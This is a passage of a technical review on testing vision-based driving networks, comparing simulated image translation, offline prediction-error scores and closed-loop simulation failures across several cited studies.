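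The existing metrics did not track these changes consistently, and the better translator for one task was not always better for the other. One would expect this if a metric measures the whole image while a network depends on a small part of it. For example, erasing a thin lane line may ruin the steering prediction, even though it changes far fewer pixels than replacing the sky, which may have no effect.

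Lambertenghi and Stocco found stronger correlations with metrics adapted to the task. One of these, OC-TSS, uses a segmentation network to mark a single relevant class in both images, such as the road for lane keeping, and scores how well the marked areas agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). This directly checks one aspect of label preservation, but it can miss the loss of lane markings if the road keeps its outline.

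The paper calls the networks' responses "behaviour", but it measures all of them offline. A high correlation would help a tester choose the translator that best reproduces real prediction errors, but it would not show that this translator also reproduces departures from the lane.

Paired metrics are also hard to apply because simulated scenes seldom come with matching photographs. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids the need for matched photographs by separating the style of an image from its content and measuring the difference in style between real and synthetic datasets. However, the score is of limited use for testing because it does not measure changes in content, such as when a translation gets the style right but removes a pedestrian.

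### Generated scenery in the driving loop

Unlike CycleGAN, diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image, so they can start from noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. A text description such as "a road in autumn" can guide the steps. Testers can use a model already trained on a broad range of images, whereas CycleGAN needs a collection of images in each new style. However, each image can take seconds to produce, and successive frames may have quite different scenery.

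Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways to use these models in a driving simulator made by Udacity:

- Instruction-editing gives the model the whole image and a command, such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting keeps the road pixels exactly as they are and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then reworks the whole image so that the road and its new surroundings fit together, using the edges in the original image as a guide.

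The diffusion models were too slow to run while the car was driving, so the researchers trained a CycleGAN on 2,000 pairs of original and altered images for each condition and strategy. It took about 12 milliseconds per image, while the diffusion models took roughly 0.9 to 2.2 seconds. During a run, the CycleGAN altered each camera image, and an automatic validator used OC-TSS to check the road in the altered image before the driving network received the image. The original simulator still moved the car, so the tester always knew the car's true position on the road.

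The validator rejected any image with an OC-TSS score below 0.9. To check the validator, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and altered images and asked whether the road was the same. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. The validator had wrongly accepted three of these, which the article reports as an error rate of 3%. But the rate was 6% among the images a tester would use, since three of the 51 accepted images showed a different road. Each run lasted 2,000 simulation steps, so even a low error rate could give the network a fair number of images that show the wrong road.

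The validator checks geometry but cannot detect whether physical conditions have changed the correct steering. A car needs different handling on snow, for example, but the simulator would still move it as if the road were dry. Baresi and colleagues therefore left out snow and rain.

They tested four lane-keeping networks, including DAVE-2 and a version of Chauffeur, in nine conditions ranging from a sunny afternoon to a dust storm. The 108 runs produced 600 failures, counting both collisions and departures from the road. The simulator's own weather and lighting conditions had produced 31. Adding up the published results by strategy gives a less encouraging picture:

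| Strategy | Realism, as rated by people | Images rejected by the validator | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | Lowest | About 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | Middle | Less than 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | Highest | 12% | 92 |

The least realistic images, made by instruction-editing, produced more than two-thirds of the failures. Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations. Unrealistic images may cause the networks to fail even when the road is correct, and instruction-editing also moved the images furthest from the training data. If the first explanation is right, many of the 411 failures are false alarms. Under the second, the failures could still reflect real weaknesses, because a real dust storm is also unlike the training data. The pattern comes from the three convolutional networks, since the fourth network, a vision transformer, had similar totals under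 all three strategies (49, 33 and 46).

Of the 600 failures, 69 occurred in sunny, summer and afternoon conditions, which the researchers had chosen because they were close to the training images. A network that had learned to drive in such conditions should have handled them, so these runs are worth checking early for faults in the generated images.

There is some evidence that the altered images contain useful information. When Baresi and colleagues retrained the networks with them, misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average. They also tried the method in CARLA, a simulator with urban traffic, on InterFuser, a system that uses three cameras and LiDAR. With altered camera images and unchanged LiDAR data, InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. It did neither with the original images. The researchers did not test any of these failures on a real car.

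In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini and Nejati (2024) translated simulated test images to resemble the images on which the network had been trained. They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer (which repaints one image in the style of another), and their own translator, SAEVAE. The tests covered lane keeping and object detection and included 100 closed-loop scenarios in the BeamNG simulator.

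Translation narrowed the loss of accuracy on simulated images, most of all with SAEVAE, and did not reduce the number of faults found. It also strengthened the correlation between offline and closed-loop results. However, the lane-keeping experiments used a set called Udacity Jungle in place of real-world images. The closed-loop tests therefore show that translation can help when training and test images differ, but not whether the remaining failures would occur on a road.

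A change in the number of failures is hard to interpret without that check. Suppose a network fails 50 simulated tests, 30 of which it would also fail in reality, and translation removes 15 of the failures. The simulated count drops to 35 whichever failures are removed. If all 15 were false alarms, the share of credible failures rises from 60% to 86%. If all 15 were real, the share falls to 43%, and half of the real failures no longer show up in simulation.

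Baresi and colleagues used generative translation in closed-loop simulation, as did Amini and Nejati. Lambertenghi and colleagues' description of the method as limited to offline testing, in their 2025 study with a physical model car, is therefore too broad. That study instead blended virtual objects into live camera images, which leaves most of the picture real.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

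Neural reconstruction starts from the recording of a particular drive instead of a general visual style. Gaussian splatting, one form of it, represents the scene as a very large number of soft three-dimensional blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. A program renders the blobs from the recording camera's position, compares the result with the recorded frame, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Once it has fitted them to all the frames, it can render the same street from positions the car never occupied.

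A reconstruction more thoroughly solves the problem that Bojarski and colleagues faced when they shifted recorded frames to follow DAVE-2's steering. Unlike their flat-ground transformation, a reconstruction includes depth, so when the virtual car moves sideways, a parked van and the building behind it shift by different amounts.

Baresi and colleagues mention UniSim, an earlier learned simulator that turns a single recorded drive into a closed-loop simulation with several sensors. They argue that learned simulators in general are poorly suited to testing whole driving systems because they lack a physical model, so their collisions may be inaccurate and cause false alarms. This objection is strongest for simulators that also learn how the car moves. If a reconstruction supplies only the images, a conventional vehicle model can still calculate the motion.

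A harder problem is that the reconstruction is most accurate along the path the car took during recording. Further to the side, the program has to render surfaces that the cameras saw poorly or not at all. A lane-keeping failure takes the virtual car off that path, so the images may be least reliable as the failure develops. If a lane line blurs after the virtual car has drifted a metre, the blur may cause the network's next mistake.

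A tester can easily check part of this by rendering the reconstruction from the recorded positions and comparing the network's output on each rendered image with its output on the matching original frame. Footage from a second drive along the same street in a different position, not used to build the reconstruction, would extend the check to views away from the first path. Neither comparison tests a driving failure, so the tester would also have to let the network drive the same stretch of road in both the reconstruction and a physical car, and see whether it fails in the same places.

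Few studies, whatever technique they examine, measure enough to connect image appearance with test outcomes. In their 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% of 235 studies try to reduce the reality gap and 94% report some measurement or validation. But only 61, about a quarter, use metrics from more than one of four families: the match between simulated and real sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not necessarily show that a particular visual difference turned a pass into a fail.

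## Why closed-loop driving reveals failures that prediction errors miss

A network that scores well on a fixed set of images can still drive a car out of its lane, because its steering errors affect the images it receives next. More realistic images do not remove this effect. In more than half of the simulated drives run by Ul Haq and colleagues, the network passed offline testing but failed online. Stocco and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different scoring method and found that prediction errors revealed nearly every failure. The results conflict mostly because the two teams measured errors on different images.

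### How a steering error changes the next image

Suppose a car is driving along a straight road at speed *v*, and its front wheels are off by a small constant angle δ (in radians). Let *L* be the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. After time *t*, the car's heading has turned away from the road by about ψ, and the car has moved sideways by about *y*:

$$\psi \approx \frac{v\,\delta\,t}{L}, \qquad y \approx \frac{v^{2}\,\delta\,t^{2}}{2L}$$

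At 30 km/h, a constant steering error of half a degree moves a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase 11 centimetres sideways in the first second. The car is 45 centimetres off its line after two seconds and a metre off after three. The camera moves and turns with the car, so the lane lines shift in every new image. Even if the error lasts for only one frame, the car keeps its slightly wrong heading until something corrects it.

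If the car drifts too far to the left, the image shows this and a working network steers right. Suppose a network has a constant steering error of 0.5° to the left, but also steers 2° back to the right for every metre the car is left of centre. The two effects cancel when the car is 25 centimetres left of centre, and it can settle there. If a second network had the same error but corrected by only 0.5° per metre, the car would drift a metre before the effects cancelled.

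On images taken from the centre of the lane, these two networks have the same prediction error. Offline testing on such images measures the constant error but not the strength of the correction, which determines whether the car stays in its lane. The mean absolute error (MAE) also discards the direction of each error. A network whose errors alternate between half a degree left and half a degree right keeps the car close to its line, but it has the same MAE as a network that always steers half a degree too far left.

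Closed-loop testing has this advantage only when the network's output controls the car. For a system that only warns the driver, Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline testing to be enough. A warning can still affect how the driver steers, but the network's errors do not feed directly into the car's path.

### How fast errors can grow in theory

Steering networks learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying the recorded actions of an expert, here a human driver. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established the classic bound on how much worse than the expert such a learner can perform. If the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert also encountered, its total cost over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε.

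*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the learner is completely lost from then on and pays a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected cost is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\ \le\ \min\{T,\ \varepsilon T^{2}\}$$

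Suppose a network processes 20 images a second, makes a mistake on one image in a thousand, and stays lost after its first mistake. On average, it loses about 5 steps over five seconds of driving, 19 over ten seconds and 71 over twenty. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figures would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Each doubling of the time nearly quadruples the steps lost because a longer drive gives the network more chances to get lost and more time to stay lost. This roughly quadratic growth is separate from the square in the formula for sideways drift, which comes from the geometry of a turning car.

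The bound describes the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that some problems reach quadratic growth, but also shows when growth is only linear. If any single mistake adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most *uT*ε. The value of *u* stays small when the expert can recover within a few steps, as a competent driver usually can after a small drift. However, ε in this second bound is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into, which a tester who has only the expert's images cannot measure.

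Ross and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which karts can fall off a track floating in space. A simple learned controller set the steering five times a second from the game image. Training it on more laps driven by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover. The team then used DAgger, a method in which the learner drives, the expert supplies the correct steering for the situations that result, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of this, the kart no longer fell off.

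The later paper *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that no learning method can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound for a deterministic expert grows only linearly if the same network acts at every step, can in principle represent the expert, and is trained with a particular loss function. A steering network meets the first condition, which is encouraging.

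But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such results do not carry over to continuous actions such as steering. Those results require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do this when choosing among a few chess moves, but a predicted steering angle is almost always slightly wrong. They prove that on some tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves.

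They also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies such demonstrations and action chunking, in which the learner commits to several actions at a time. Exponential growth does not always occur in practice, either. Foster and colleagues experimented with a simulated walking robot, whose actions are also continuous, and found that performance did not worsen as the task got longer.

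The theory therefore does not predict how fast errors will grow for a particular car. It does show that low error on the expert's images alone cannot guarantee good driving, because those images lack information about situations the expert avoided.

### The 90 PreScan scenarios

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often this happens in the PreScan simulator. They generated 90 scenarios, enough to include every pair of values of their 32 scene attributes, and this time allowed rain, snow and fog. For each scenario, they measured a network's MAE offline and the car's maximum distance from the centre of the lane (MDCL) online. They applied their usual limits of 0.1 for MAE and 0.7 for MDCL.

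| Network | Passed both | Failed online only | Failed offline only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
| All three | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

Offline and online testing disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. The rank correlation between MAE and MDCL was below 0.5 for every network. The team looked for conditions under which the two methods reliably agree, without much success. A trustworthy offline result would save the time needed for simulation, which could be up to half an hour per scenario.

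Across the three networks, 224 of the 270 runs failed online. Offline testing had flagged only 74 of those failures, or 33%.

Of the 76 runs with an offline alarm, 74 also failed online, a result Ul Haq and colleagues stress. Most of this agreement could be expected by chance, because 83% of all runs failed online and 76 alarms placed at random would have matched about 63 failures. The alarms were still somewhat informative, since 97% of the flagged runs failed online compared with 77% of the others. But only 46 runs passed online, so there were few chances for a false alarm. The same offline test might produce many more false alarms on an easier set of roads.

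The two exceptions were very close to the limits. Autumn had an MAE of 0.104 and an MDCL of 0.667, and Komanda had an MAE of 0.109 and an MDCL of 0.695. The researchers found that the car had stayed within the limit only because the road was short.

Some of the disagreement between the two tests comes from comparing a maximum with an average. MDCL records the worst moment of a drive, so it can never fall as the drive continues, while MAE is an average and has no tendency to rise. The size of this effect therefore depends on the length of the road. For example, a network with a 10% chance of drifting too far in any ten seconds of driving would fail 10% of ten-second drives and 47% of one-minute drives, even with the same MAE in both.

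The disagreement rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, the first version of the study, used 50 random scenarios and found that offline and online testing disagreed in 44% of them for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur's rate nearly doubled in the later set, mainly because it failed offline testing in 17% of the scenarios instead of 48%. In both versions, offline testing was almost never stricter than online testing.

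### Whether the simulated images caused the failures

An 83% failure rate is very high for networks that did well in a public steering challenge. These networks had learned from real images but had to drive using PreScan's simulated ones, which included weather absent from the Udacity test video. They might have kept a real car in its lane on many of the same roads.

Ul Haq and colleagues regard this as settled by their earlier comparison of simulated and recorded images, but their own account of the online failures undermines this argument. In one run, the prediction error on every image was below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. They conclude that small errors had accumulated. In the earlier comparison, the mean difference in MAE was about 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2° for Chauffeur. If errors below 1° can take a car out of its lane,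 differences of this size are not negligible in closed-loop driving, even if they make little difference to an offline score.

Some evidence suggests that artificial-looking images were not the main cause of the online failures. Chauffeur had much larger errors on simulated images than the other two networks, but it failed online in slightly fewer scenarios (72, against 76 for each of the others). If the images had been the main cause, Chauffeur should have failed most often.

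Retraining the networks on PreScan images and repeating the drives would have helped to separate the causes, but the study did not do this. The copies that Stocco and colleagues trained separately for each environment all completed their normal laps without leaving the track, as one would expect if unfamiliar images cause many failures. But these copies drove in clear conditions on the same small track they had trained on, so the test was also much easier.

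This doubt does not undermine the comparison between the two kinds of testing, since the networks received PreScan images in both. But the study contains no evidence on how many of the 224 online failures would occur on a road, and the 83% figure is weak evidence of how these networks would drive a real car.

### What an error of 2.5 degrees does to a car

The number of disagreements also depends on the offline limit of 2.5°. Ul Haq and colleagues chose this limit to match a drift of one metre over 22.5 metres of road, the distance a car covers in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The 2.7 seconds is a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react and brake, and 30 km/h is the slowest speed in their scenarios on normal roads.

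Their calculation treats a steering error as an error in the car's direction of travel. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes steering the same way, so that a steering command of θ turns the camera's view by θ a moment later. If the front wheels are instead off by a constant 2.5°, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase follows a circle with a radius of about 62 metres and is 4 metres to the side after travelling 22.5 metres.

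The angle might instead be that of the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels. According to *vehicle status steering status*, a page in the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, software typically calculates the road-wheel angle from the steering-wheel angle and a gear ratio. With a typical ratio of 15 to 1, a 2.5° error at the steering wheel turns the road wheels by only a sixth of a degree, and the car drifts less than 30 centimetres.

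| What is off by 2.5° | Sideways drift after 22.5 m | Constant error that causes 1 m of drift | Equivalent MAE limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | 0.98 m | 2.5° | 0.10 |
| Front wheels | 4.0 m | 0.6° | 0.024 |
| Steering wheel, geared 15 to 1 | 0.27 m | 9.2° | 0.37 |

On the second reading, the offline limit should have been 0.024, and all three networks would have failed on the real Udacity images, where their MAEs ranged from 0.034 to 0.055. On the third, the limit should have been 0.37, and offline testing would have raised very few alarms. Ul Haq and colleagues say that their conclusion also holds with a limit of 0.05, but this covers only a small part of the range from 0.024 to 0.37.

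They could not confirm which reading is correct because the labels have no stated unit and may not even be in degrees. Some cars log the steering-wheel angle in radians, as in ROS's *SteeringReport*, a message format for robotics software, though nothing in that format's definition connects it to the Udacity recordings. If the labels were steering-wheel angles in radians, an error of 0.1 would be 5.7° at the steering wheel and would cause about 0.6 metres of drift. A wrong conversion could also have affected the online tests. If the team used it to pass the networks' commands to PreScan, the simulated car would have turned too sharply or not sharply enough, and the conversion would have caused some of its departures.

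Even if the unit were known, no single MAE limit would correspond to one metre of drift on every drive. All these calculations assume that the error stays constant for 2.7 seconds and that the network does not react as the car drifts. The drift also depends on speed. At 60 km/h, an error of 2.5° at the front wheels would put the car about 16 metres to the side in the same time.

### The objections from the replication

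Stocco and colleagues raise two objections to how the original study measured offline errors. The labels came from PreScan's autopilot, which knows the layout of the road and can follow the lane almost perfectly. When a network lets the car drift off the road, it receives quite different images from those along the autopilot's path, so the autopilot's steering angle at the same point in the scenario may be wrong for the network's position. For example, going straight is correct for a car in the middle of a straight road but wrong for one at the edge, which should steer back.

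They also object to averaging the error over a whole drive. Suppose a drive lasts a minute, with an error of 0.02 for the first 57 seconds and 0.5 for the last three, as the car leaves the road. The mean absolute error is (57 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.044, so the network passes comfortably despite its large error in the last three seconds.

How far these objections apply depends on which images the networks received in the offline test. The replication describes comparing the angles a network predicted during its own drive with the angles the autopilot chose during a separate one. Ul Haq and colleagues instead describe giving each network a prepared set of images already labelled by the simulator. In that case the labels matched the images, and the average could not have hidden the bad final seconds of the network's failing drive, because the images did not come from that drive.

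On either description, the published errors cannot show what the network was doing as the car left its lane. This weakens the claim that small errors accumulated. In the run with errors below 1°, the network may have made a steady series of small errors in the same direction, or a few small errors may have taken the car to a position from which the network steered very badly. The offline score would be the same in both cases.

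### The three seconds before a failure

To avoid these problems, Stocco and colleagues scored the images from the failing drive itself, and only those from just before the failure. They used the Donkey Car, the small model car, and its simulator, and proceeded as follows:

1. They let Autumn and Chauffeur drive a lap while a program corrupted the camera images with noise, blur, artificial fog and other effects, which made the car leave the track.
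2. They found the first image in which the car was off the track and took the three seconds before it, or 63 images. They call this the pre-failure window.
3. For each image in the window, they searched the training data from the same part of the track for the most similar image, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), and took its steering angle as the label.
4. They computed the MAE over the window and counted a value of 0.1 or more as an offline alarm.

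The third step works only if the training data includes images of a car near the edge of the track. The team had deliberately recorded drives near the edge to teach the networks to recover, as imitation learning theory would recommend.

Each network had 18 failing cases in each setting, together with 18 "nominal" cases from normal driving without corrupted images.

| Setting | Network | Failing cases flagged | Nominal cases flagged | Agreement |
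|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulator | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical car | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical car | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

For the last row, the article's text and table totals give no missed failures, as above, but the table's individual entries give two, which would lower the agreement to 81%. The difference does not affect the overall result.

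The team also applied the original whole-drive method to its simulated runs, using a lap driven by hand for the labels. According to the article's table, the original method flagged 16 of the 36 failures, compared with 34 for the new one. The text gives the original method's disagreement rates as 50% and 22%, but the table's figures work out to 31% and 25%. This comparison is the best evidence for the replication's argument because only the scoring changed, while the networks, the failures and the limit of 0.1 stayed the same.

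The team changed the labels and the averaging together, so it is harder to tell which change caused the improvement. The 72 failing runs contained 4,665 images, an average of 65 each, barely more than the 63 in a window. If this count covers each whole run, the window spanned nearly the entire drive, and most of the improvement must have come from the new labels.

The failures also came from corrupting the images, which can make a network's output badly wrong almost at once, and large sudden errors are easy to detect. A slow drift like the one Ul Haq and colleagues describe would be harder to find. Stocco and colleagues do report that errors accumulated in most of the sequences that led to a failure, so their replication supports the idea of accumulation. They dispute only the claim that offline errors cannot reveal it.

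The nominal cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent drives would, because all 18 for a given network and setting came from a single lap. At the car's top speed of 1.4 metres a second, a lap of the 11-metre track takes about eight seconds, which is only long enough for two three-second windows that don't overlap. The absence of false alarms in the simulator's 36 nominal cases therefore reflects only two good laps, one for each network.

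On the physical car, nine of the 36 nominal cases produced a false alarm. The researchers examined the four from the Autumn network and found that it drove differently from the person who supplied the labels. In one case, the person was still correcting the car's path after a bend while the network steered nearly straight. In another, the person took a right-hand bend with about 10° of steering and the network used the full 16°. In a third, the network began turning left a few frames earlier. Each difference counted as a large error, but the car stayed on the track.

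The limit of 0.1 also corresponds to a smaller angle here than in the original study. Full steering on the Donkey Car is about 16°, so 0.1 is 1.6° instead of 2.5°. The model track also has much tighter bends than the Udacity roads, and ordinary steering angles on it vary by more than four times the limit. A network that misjudges a bend will therefore easily exceed the limit.

### How both results can be right

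Ul Haq and colleagues asked whether a tester can predict a failure from labelled images before the network drives, and found that in most cases the tester cannot. Stocco and colleagues examined failures that had already occurred and found that, in nearly every case, the network's predictions were already wrong shortly before the failure. This pre-failure window starts three seconds before the car leaves the track, so a tester can locate it only afterwards, and its images exist only because the network drove there. The method is therefore useful for finding out what went wrong in a failed test, but it does not replace running the test.

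A tester could apply the same score by comparing each new image with the training data as the car drives. This would not require knowing in advance where the failure is, but it would still be an online test, and false alarms would be a serious problem. The replication was designed so that half of its cases were failures. Suppose that only 100 out of 10,000 three-second windows come before a failure. At the rates measured on the physical car, the score would flag about 94 of those 100 windows and a quarter of the other 9,900, so fewer than 4% of the alarms would come before a failure.

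If a network leaves its lane in PreScan but has a low error on a recording of a similar road, the failure could still be real rather than a product of the simulator. The recording lacks the views that a drifting car would have, so a low error is expected either way.

Stocco and colleagues suggest that their method could also work with existing recordings such as Udacity's. The recordings would need images that resemble the ones before the failure, with steering angles that show how a driver recovered. A careful driver who stays near the middle of the lane produces very few of these. To check such failures, a researcher would need to deliberately approach the edge of the lane in some drives, or use side-mounted cameras and calculate the steering that would bring the car back.

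## Whether offline scores can predict closed-loop results

Closed-loop testing takes a lot of simulation time, while scoring a network on stored images requires no driving. If offline scores predicted closed-loop results, engineers could skip many of the slow runs. They could use the scores to choose which networks to test in closed loop, or which scenarios to run for a particular network. Most studies deal only with the choice between networks. They score many networks offline, let each one drive, and calculate how strongly the two sets of results correlate. The driving nearly always takes place in a simulator, so even a perfect correlation would not be direct evidence that offline scores predict performance on real roads.

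### Better images and better error measures

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA. The networks differed in training data, depth and loss function, among other things, and the researchers tested each one at several stages of training. For the offline score, they recorded drives by a program that knew the map and the position of every vehicle. For the online score, each network steered 25 trips through traffic while the program controlled the throttle and brakes. All the images came from CARLA, so the reality gap did not affect the comparison.

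The table shows how strongly several offline errors correlated with the success rate, the share of trips that reached their destination. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The figures come from a town and weather that the networks had not trained on, and exclude the half of the networks with the worst offline scores.

| Offline images | Error measure | Correlation with success rate |
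|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | Mean squared error | 0.54 |
| Front camera and two side cameras | Mean squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera | Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Thresholded relative error | 0.64 |
| Front camera | Quantised classification error | 0.65 |

Changing the test images did the most to help offline scores predict closed-loop results. The side cameras pointed 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. The disturbed drives include images of the car recovering. Both kinds of image test whether a network steers back, which images from a well-driven car seldom do.

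The better error measures ignore some of the differences between the network's steering and the program's. Quantised classification error only compares whether each steered left, straight or right. Thresholded relative error counts the images on which the error is at least 10% of the correct steering angle, so a small error counts on a straight road but not in a sharp bend. Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over consecutive images, did not improve the correlation, which is surprising because errors accumulate in closed-loop driving.

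The small differences between the last three rows probably mean little, because many of the points in each correlation are the same network at different stages of training. The 0.77 is more impressive than it looks, because success rate had the same correlation with another closed-loop measure, the distance driven between infractions.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar prediction errors, one of which crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a brief but large error in a turn, which barely changed its average error. A similar problem appeared when the researchers scored three other networks on real dashcam videos, without letting them drive. These networks chose the right action on 78% to 83% of all images, but on only 32% to 51% of those taken in turns.

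An engineer may care less about the correlation than about picking the best network. In 12 small comparisons, each varying one aspect of training, the network with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in 6. The network with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in 10. Some comparisons were very close, however. In one, the four networks completed zero, one, two and one of their 25 trips.

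The better offline measures predicted closed-loop results less well in harder traffic. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving network on longer CARLA routes. Their main online measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Quantised classification error had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score, and thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56.

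Their own measure gives more weight to errors on images the network is uncertain about. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network on the same image several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the output varied. The new measure raised the correlation to 0.69. But it had an advantage, because it combines several errors in proportions that the researchers optimised, while the older measures had nothing comparable to tune.

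Aich and colleagues also used small physical vehicles, so some of their closed-loop results come from real driving. In short staged tests with traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with every online measure. On longer outdoor routes, the ordinary absolute error correlated better with the driving score. The offline images were also real, so these tests support offline scoring on a small scale but do not show whether simulated failures transfer.

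### Looking for closed-loop runs to skip

A correlation across networks does not tell an engineer which scenarios to skip. Ul Haq and colleagues tackled that problem by looking for conditions under which the offline and online verdicts on a scenario agree. The online verdicts came from PreScan. Their 32 scene attributes allow more than 2³² combinations, far too many to simulate, so they searched in three steps:

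1. They took their original 90 scenarios and trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to predict whether the two verdicts agreed. They kept the attributes that mattered most to the prediction: six for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda.
2. They added scenarios to cover every combination of values for any three of the selected attributes, or for both of Komanda's. They then used RIPPER, an algorithm that learns if-then rules from labelled examples.
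3. For each rule, they kept generating scenarios that met its condition until the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was no wider than about ±0.1.

The whole study used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. It produced nine rules:

| Network | Condition | Predicted verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Dashed line on the kerb side | Disagree | 0.61 |
| Autumn | Curved road | Disagree | 0.95 |
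| Autumn | Anything else | Agree | 0.61 |
| Chauffeur | Fog lights on | Agree | 0.58 |
| Chauffeur | Straight road with pavement as the surrounding ground | Agree | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | Curved road | Agree | 0.55 |
| Chauffeur | Anything else | Disagree | 0.76 |
| Komanda | Rain and no buildings | Agree | 0.59 |
| Komanda | Anything else | Disagree | 0.67 |

No rule predicted agreement with a final accuracy above 0.71. The rule that reached this figure predicts that Chauffeur's verdicts agree on straight roads surrounded by pavement. Its accuracy after the second step was 0.90 ± 0.18, but by the usual formula for a proportion, an interval that wide corresponds to only about ten scenarios. Narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 80 scenarios, and by then the accuracy had dropped to 0.71. A drop was expected because RIPPER chose the rule for its good fit to the early scenarios, which was partly luck.

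An engineer who used this rule to skip closed-loop runs would misjudge about 29% of them. Most of these errors would be missed lane departures, because offline testing was nearly always more lenient than closed-loop testing.

To save runs, an engineer most needs to know when to trust an offline pass, since the networks failed online after most of their offline passes. None of the rules identifies which passes to trust. Predicting agreement is also the wrong aim here, because the verdicts agree when a network fails both tests. Ul Haq and colleagues explain the rule about Chauffeur and curved roads by saying that Chauffeur predicts steering badly on curves, so both kinds of testing detect the problem.

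The rule for Autumn on curved roads is more useful, because it identifies closed-loop runs that an engineer should keep. But the rule for Chauffeur predicts the opposite for the same roads, with an accuracy little better than chance. The researchers attribute such differences to the networks' designs and training. Komanda, for example, uses the whole image and is the only network with rules about weather and buildings. A team would therefore have to repeat the search for every new network, which could easily take more simulation than it saved.

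### Scoring a planned path on real recordings

Newer driving networks often output a planned path (a series of positions for the next few seconds) instead of a steering angle. The traditional offline score for a path is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. It penalises safe paths that differ from the human driver's, although there is often more than one safe way to pass an obstacle.

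A planner can also achieve a low displacement error without looking at the road. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *NAVSIM*, about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving, and a planner can usually predict the human's path by continuing the car's current motion. A small network called AD-MLP matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes although it received only the car's own motion and no camera images, so it would have no way of detecting a pedestrian on a road.

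NAVSIM, the benchmark that Dauner and colleagues built, scores what would happen if the car followed the planned path. The network receives real camera images from one moment of a recorded drive, and sometimes LiDAR data, and plans the next four seconds. A program then moves a simple model of the car along that path on a map, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The network receives no new images during the four seconds, so the test is still offline. The score for each scene is

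$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

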